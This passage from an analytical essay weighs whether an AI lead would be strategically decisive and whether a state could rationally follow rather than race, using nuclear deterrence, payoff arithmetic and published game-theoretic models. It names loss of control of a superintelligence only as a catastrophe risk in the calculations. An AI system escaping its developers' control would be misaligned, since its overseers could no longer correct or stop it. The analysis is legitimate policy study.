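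A rival that cannot afford a countermeasure will effectively never field it, however early the warning. A fast takeoff might cut the leader's costs but not its rival's, as in the case Pimpale describes, though netting and decoys would stay cheap. Nobody can settle this without knowing how far AI lowers the cost of physical work.

Occupying a large country with robots would take even more manufacturing, because it might require hundreds of thousands of them. A superintelligence that worked out how to persuade or divide the population might need far fewer. So a fast takeoff in software would weaken the claim about occupation only slowly, as factories built the robots, unless persuasion turned out to be much more powerful than it has been.

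### Forces and plans that already exist

Dispersed nuclear forces, the fourth case in the table, hold up best against a fast takeoff. Submarines at sea, missiles on trucks and sealed orders for commanders are in place before the leader's AI exists, so a rival that has them needs no warning and no time to field a countermeasure, even if takeoff happens overnight.

A rival's nuclear forces count against decisive advantage only if they would survive the weapon the leader builds. Suppose the leader's AI takes three months to learn to find mobile launchers in satellite images it already has. If the rival needs a year to find out and another three months to hang netting and change its driving routines, its launchers are exposed for 12 months. If it already takes these precautions, they may never be exposed. Submarines are safer, because the leader would have to build new sensors to find them. If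 that took 24 months, and the rival noticed after six and needed another twelve to move its submarines into protected waters, it would be ready six months early.

An attack on nuclear command networks best fits a fast takeoff, since it needs little hardware and could stay secret until the day of use. Rigorous air gaps, printed codes and standing orders defend against it, and they too work best if governments put them in place beforehand. Some preparations are themselves risky. Fearon notes that a technologically sophisticated state fearing a disarming strike could hide nuclear weapons in its enemy's territory, on the seabed or in remote orbits. Winter-Levy warns that launchers have more accidents when they drive faster.

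Randomised plans are robust to a fast takeoff because it would not let the leader predict a coin toss that a general has yet to make. Randomising can protect the route of a missile truck as well as the direction of an attack, but it cannot protect a silo, which stays in one place.

### Arguing against unlimited powers

An advocate can always reply that a superintelligence would find some way around these defences too. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. In his example, a state can air-gap its nuclear command systems to stop AGI from taking them over, but he is not sure what anyone could do if AGI then brainwashed or blackmailed the people who run them. If AGI built a perfect missile shield, a rival could smuggle in small nuclear devices. Fearon writes that AGI detecting all the smugglers "would really be something."

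His objection is that if an advocate may assume any power that physics allows, the list of possible threats is endless and no policy can protect against them. The only rational response would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because no system of accountability could make it safe to trust even one's own government with them. This is a good argument against attributing arbitrary powers to superintelligence, and it undermines many casual claims that whoever builds it will rule the world.

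The charge that arguments about superintelligence are Calvinball, a game whose rules are made up during play, works less well against specific claims. An AI that searches existing satellite images for launchers, or finds flaws in a rival's command software, extends things that AI can already do. The difficulty of imagining superintelligence also doesn't make a surprise less likely. Sceptics can make up the rules too, by assuming that rivals will find a countermeasure to everything.

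Under the timing rule, an advocate has to say how long the leader would take to field the weapon and whether anyone would see it coming, and a sceptic has to say how long a countermeasure would take and who could afford it. Both can at least offer a range for most of the weapons in this debate, but not for mind control. If it worked, it would need no factories and might give no warning. Under the rule, its owner's window would last until a rival had the same power. Fearon doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five biggest problems in that case.

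## Whether a state can rationally choose to follow

A government has to choose its AI policy before anyone knows whether a lead would be decisive. It can race for first place, or it can stay close behind the leader and take more care. Doubts about decisive advantage favour following, but how strongly depends on what the state would lose if those doubts were mistaken.

### How likely dominance would have to be

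Racing pays when

p × q × D > c

Here p is the chance that a lead proves decisive, q is how much racing reduces the state's chance of coming second, and D is the loss from being dominated. The term c is the added downside of racing, including extra spending and a higher risk of accidents and war.

Suppose racing cuts a state's chance of coming second from 90 to 50 percent, so q is 0.4, and let D be 100 and c be 5. Racing is then worthwhile only if p is above 12.5 percent, so a government that put p at 5 percent would follow. If D were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 1.25 percent and the same government would race. Convincing ministers that a lead is probably not decisive therefore does not by itself give them a good reason to follow. When the possible loss is vast, they need either near-certainty that a lead is not decisive or a way to reduce p or D.

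A state can buy protection, such as well-hidden missiles and isolated command networks, to make a rival's lead less likely to be decisive. In the next table, D is 1,000, and protection costs 10 and cuts p from 5 percent to 1 percent.

| Choice | Chance of coming second | Expected loss from domination | Cost of racing and protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow without protection | 90% | 45 | 0 | 45 |
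| Race without protection | 50% | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Race with protection | 50% | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Follow with protection | 90% | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Protection is worth buying whether the state races or follows, and it makes following slightly better than racing. But if protection cut p only to 2 percent, the loss would be 25 from racing and 28 from following. A follower therefore needs very good protection. It also needs a serious AI programme of its own, because p rises with the rival's lead.

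The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, which makes racing look better than it is. Suppose neither state is racing and each has an even chance of coming second. If one starts to race, its chance of coming second might fall to 10 percent, so q is 0.4. If the other then races too, the odds return to even, so q is zero and both states incur c without gaining an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. But they doubt that any opponent is certain to, and they argue that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

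### When the cost of racing grows with the prize

A very large D does not by itself justify racing, because a state that loses control of its own superintelligence may lose as much as one that a rival dominates. If the two losses are equal and the main drawback of racing is the added chance of losing control, D appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Racing is then the better choice only if p × q is greater than that added chance. If q is 0.4 and racing adds two percentage points of risk, p would have to exceed 5 percent.

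In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the assumptions behind racing make it self-defeating, because its risks are greatest when winning matters most. If a lead would be decisive, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Such a lead would also require an AI that improves extremely quickly and can defeat the armed forces of great powers, so it would be hard to control and disastrous to lose control of. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their own country, which makes a coup far more likely.

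Their argument can be put in terms of the same rule. Suppose the extra danger arises only if a lead would be decisive. Then p multiplies the cost as well as the benefit, and it drops out. Leaving money aside, racing pays only if

q × D > e × L

where e is how much racing adds to the chance of a catastrophe and L is the loss from one. With q at 0.4 and a catastrophe as bad as domination, racing is self-defeating only if it adds more than 40 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad as domination, four points are enough.

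The result therefore depends on how a government compares human extinction with foreign rule. Katzke and Futerman assume that states consider the two equally bad. This assumption makes their case harder to prove, since 40 points is a lot of extra risk and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that advocates of racing leave out large costs, but not that those costs always outweigh the benefit.

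The only risk that counts against racing is the risk a state adds by doing so. If a rival is going to race recklessly whatever anyone else does, much of the danger exists already. Advocates can also argue that racing makes AI safer in one respect, because researchers learn most about controlling AI by studying the most capable systems, and those systems can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument fairly, though they oppose racing. The argument gives a state good reason to work near the frontier, but a state three months behind the leader could do nearly all the same safety research.

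Winning the race may also be worth less than it appears. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. If any of this failed, the United States would have won the race without gaining the security it raced for.

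### Why the published models leave little room for a follower

Game theorists have modelled the choice in several ways. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B, which covers what it gains as the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance is x, which is less than half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

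The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The condition matches the rule for racing, with 0.5 − x in place of q and A − B in place of p × D. Suppose x is 0.1 and c is 5. If A − B is 20, the left side is 8 and both countries accelerate, although each would be better off if neither did. If A − B is 10, the left side is 4 and the countries are in a coordination game, where each does what it expects its rival to do. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable even when the danger is smaller than the prize, since here a danger of 5 is enough against a prize of 10.

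Abraham and colleagues also model a race that continues for many rounds, in which careful development may bring better returns in the meantime. In the first example, accelerating gains 8 and costs 5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year, restraint holds as long as a careful year is worth at least 0.33 more than an accelerated one. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 3. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, governments have little time left to arrange it.

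In this model, a country should never follow a rival that has already accelerated, because the model assumes that both countries bear the full cost c once either one accelerates. The other country can then accelerate at no extra cost and improve its odds. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might increase the danger, which would change the game. If it added an extra cost of 5, a country with 4 to gain from accelerating would do better to follow. Whether a country can rationally follow in the model therefore depends on the assumption of a shared, fixed cost, and nobody has measured how much danger a second racer adds.

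Abraham and colleagues also allow that copying could make coming second better than coming first, in which case B would be larger than A and neither country would have any reason to accelerate. Most sceptical claims about diffusion amount to saying that A − B is smaller than advocates of racing think.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to AGI is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. Here are their payoffs beside the ones Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the case for racing.

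| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the trust-dilemma numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome were worth −90 instead of 0, the state would need to be 92 percent sure. Fear of a rival can also lead a state to build despite the risks. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, an American government that saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance of an equally bad outcome if it left superintelligence to China, would build it.

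Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence and should verify that agreement. Verification works best when outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when inspections reveal little else. They think a superintelligence project meets both conditions, because it would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who developed this theory of verification, are more pessimistic about AI in general. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and deeply entwined. Katzke and Futerman agree about ordinary AI, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their exception for superintelligence would disappear if developers learned to train such systems across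 many smaller sites.

Two newer models add the size of the gap and the possibility of sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates the point at which a frontrunner and a laggard would each pause even if the other kept racing, and how that point changes with the gap between them. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two are nearly level, so a follower has some reason to leave a visible gap, because a leader that feels safe can be more careful. But in the paper's "preemption" scenario, both states race even if they agree that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more.

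*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. In the basic version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help restraint, so its effect depends on how a model represents it. In Root's final version, shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AI weapons, can make cooperation worthwhile. If Root is right about sabotage, a state that chooses to follow should still expect a rival to attack its AI programme.

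All four models are mostly about whether two states can hold back together. Following is a different choice, because the leader may be racing the whole time. It makes sense mainly when the payoffs for first and second place are close. The models take the difference between those payoffs as given, and the arguments about nuclear deterrence, factories, copying and occupation are about how large it is.

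### Great powers, protected allies and everyone else

The answer depends on p and q, which vary from state to state. The table uses invented numbers, with D = 1,000 and c = 5 throughout.

| State | p | q | p × q × D | Does racing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI great power, nuclear forces well protected | 1% | 0.4 | 4 | Narrowly not |
| AI great power, nuclear forces exposed | 10% | 0.4 | 40 | Yes |
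| Nuclear-armed state with little advanced AI | 1% | 0.005 | 0.05 | No |
| Non-nuclear ally of a great power | 10% | 0.005 | 0.5 | No |
| Non-nuclear state without a protector | 50% | 0.005 | 2.5 | No |

Only the United States and China face a real choice between racing and following, and that choice may depend on the state of their nuclear forces. Fearon expects AGI to give little leverage over a nuclear state with well-protected forces, so he sees less reason to take costly or extreme measures for fear that China will get it first. A government that had neglected its submarines and command networks could not rely on this argument, because its forces would not be well protected.

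Russia is closer to the third row. It has little prospect of building the most advanced AI first, but its warheads would make it hard for another state to use a lead against it. Russia therefore loses little by following, apart from what it has to spend on keeping those warheads safe.

A non-nuclear ally cannot win the race either, but it can help its protector win. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, for example, supply things that American AI companies need. Its protector might not risk a nuclear war for its sake, so it may want some protection of its own. Fearon suggests conventional missiles, which would be hard to destroy if spread across submarines, bombers and trucks, for the same reasons as nuclear forces. He also expects AGI to favour defenders on land once more than one state has it, because advancing troops have to expose themselves to better surveillance and more accurate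 fire.

A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a protector has the most to fear from the leader, and racing to build AGI would do almost nothing for it. It can look for a protector, bargain with the leader early, or try to get nuclear weapons. If many governments came to believe that AI leads were decisive, more states would therefore probably acquire nuclear weapons, even though most of those governments would never try to build AGI.

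### Protection that suits a follower

A follower should start with measures that need no warning, such as dispersing its missiles and isolating its command networks. Fearon would prioritize redundant communications and secure control systems even against today's technology.

The follower's AI industry also needs protection, since a rival might attack it. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller describes three options: a state can make an attack look likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that attacking seems less necessary. Defences have to be paid for in advance and may achieve little if weak points remain, because the attacker will choose those. Threats of retaliation cost less but work badly against untraceable sabotage. Reassurance can conflict with defence, because a state cannot both hide its data centres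 and open them to prove its good intentions. But many ways of making an AI industry more resilient add little offensive power, so they should not alarm a rival much.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later turned some of these ideas into a strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy draws on measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It does not limit the pace of AI or aim to win the race. Although the advice is for the country that now leads, it may suit a follower even better, since a follower has already accepted that someone else may reach AGI first.

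The most detailed criticism, an anonymous blog's *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), praises the diagnosis but finds the remedy weak. It argues that Rideout depends on the ability to respond in time, and that if AI improves itself at machine speed, "riding out" the transition may only postpone a state's irrelevance. This is a serious objection to countering new weapons as they appear, but a much weaker one to protection that is already in place.

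The same critic argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves on intelligence gathering. They object to mutual assured AI malfunction, which relies on threats of sabotage, partly because they doubt that a state could tell when its rival was about to reach AGI. Yet they want a new National Intelligence Center for AI to spot dangerous military uses early. The two tasks differ when the military use involves new hardware, which is easier to see than a model's abilities, but not when the use is itself software.

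Frelinger and Mueller also propose a Strategic AI Response Agency, but the critic doubts that a new bureaucracy would speed anything up. Project Maven's slow path to a permanent budget supports that doubt. Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout "relatively low-cost", but it requires dispersal, duplicate equipment, new agencies and hardened infrastructure, some of which would slow AI development. These measures would burden a leader trying to keep its lead more than a follower, which loses less by moving a little more slowly.

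China might also misread the preparations, taking data centres built to survive an attack as the first step in a bid for dominance. Mueller's view that resilience threatens nobody is probably right about spare transformers and backup networks, but it is less convincing about underground data centres, because a state that no longer fears sabotage is freer to race.

Jackson (2026) makes a similar argument about economies in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He wants resilience and risk management to be core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. An economy that can absorb AI's accidents and shocks may benefit more from a slightly older model than a fragile economy does from the newest one.

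### What governments believe

Governments act on their own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value. Suppose D is 100, q is 0.4 and c is 5. If the true chance is 2 percent and a government believes it is 20 percent, it will race, spending 5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.8. If the true chance is 20 percent and the government believes it is 2 percent, it will follow, saving 5 but accepting an expected loss of 8. These two mistakes are about equally bad, but if D is 1,000, wrongly following is much worse. A government that wrongly races wastes at most 5, while one that mistakes a 20 percent chance for 1 percent accepts an expected loss of 80 to save 5. This is one reason frightened governments tend to race. That tendency counts against them only if c is larger than they think, as Katzke and Futerman argue it is.

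Mueller thinks that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how soon it arrives or what it can do. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to become unbeatable may attack to prevent it. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. He urges the American government not to oversell what AGI could do, though he concedes that it has little influence compared with companies that need to attract investment. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that integrating it widely would take more than a few years. Forecasts of its arrival have moved earlier since he wrote, which leaves leaders less time to correct their mistakes.

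RAND has tried to observe the effect of such beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reported that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

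Participants who believed that AGI brought a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American AI in ways that might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, which they evidently could not tell from the information they had.

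This roughly matches the rule, with high estimates of p × D leading to racing and high estimates of c leading to restraint. It is modest evidence about real governments. Girven, writing about the whole series for RAND, says that each exercise lasts two hours and that RAND had run 52 of them across nine scenarios. Participants brought their own beliefs, so those who already favoured a hard line towards China may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage. The exercise also shows how people advise an American president, which may tell us little about how officials in Beijing think.

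Official American statements favour winning the AI race. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. In September 2026, President Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown, according to an NPR report that Rendall and colleagues cite. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes global AI leadership as a strategic imperative for both Washington and Beijing.

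A government can want to lead without believing that a lead would be decisive. Mazarr thinks that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently acts as if a sudden, disarming advantage were close. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and open models bring long-term influence even if they are less powerful. Mueller raises the possibility that China will choose to be a "fast follower", content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of it. China would then gain more from spying on American laboratories than from attacking them, since an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company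 had built.

This picture fits China's strengths in manufacturing and deployment, but it rests on outsiders' readings of a secretive government. Even a state planning to race would have good reason to talk about diffusion. Mazarr also wrote before METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and that estimate may have changed minds in both capitals.

The two governments may also race because each misjudges the other. Amadori and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that there is currently no real race between the United States and China. He warns that it is destabilising in itself for some people in each country to expect superintelligence while others expect an ordinary technology contest. In a trust dilemma, a state that would prefer to hold back will still race if it thinks its rival is racing. When American officials promise to win the race, they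 give Chinese officials reason to believe the United States is racing, even if they only mean selling more chips and software.
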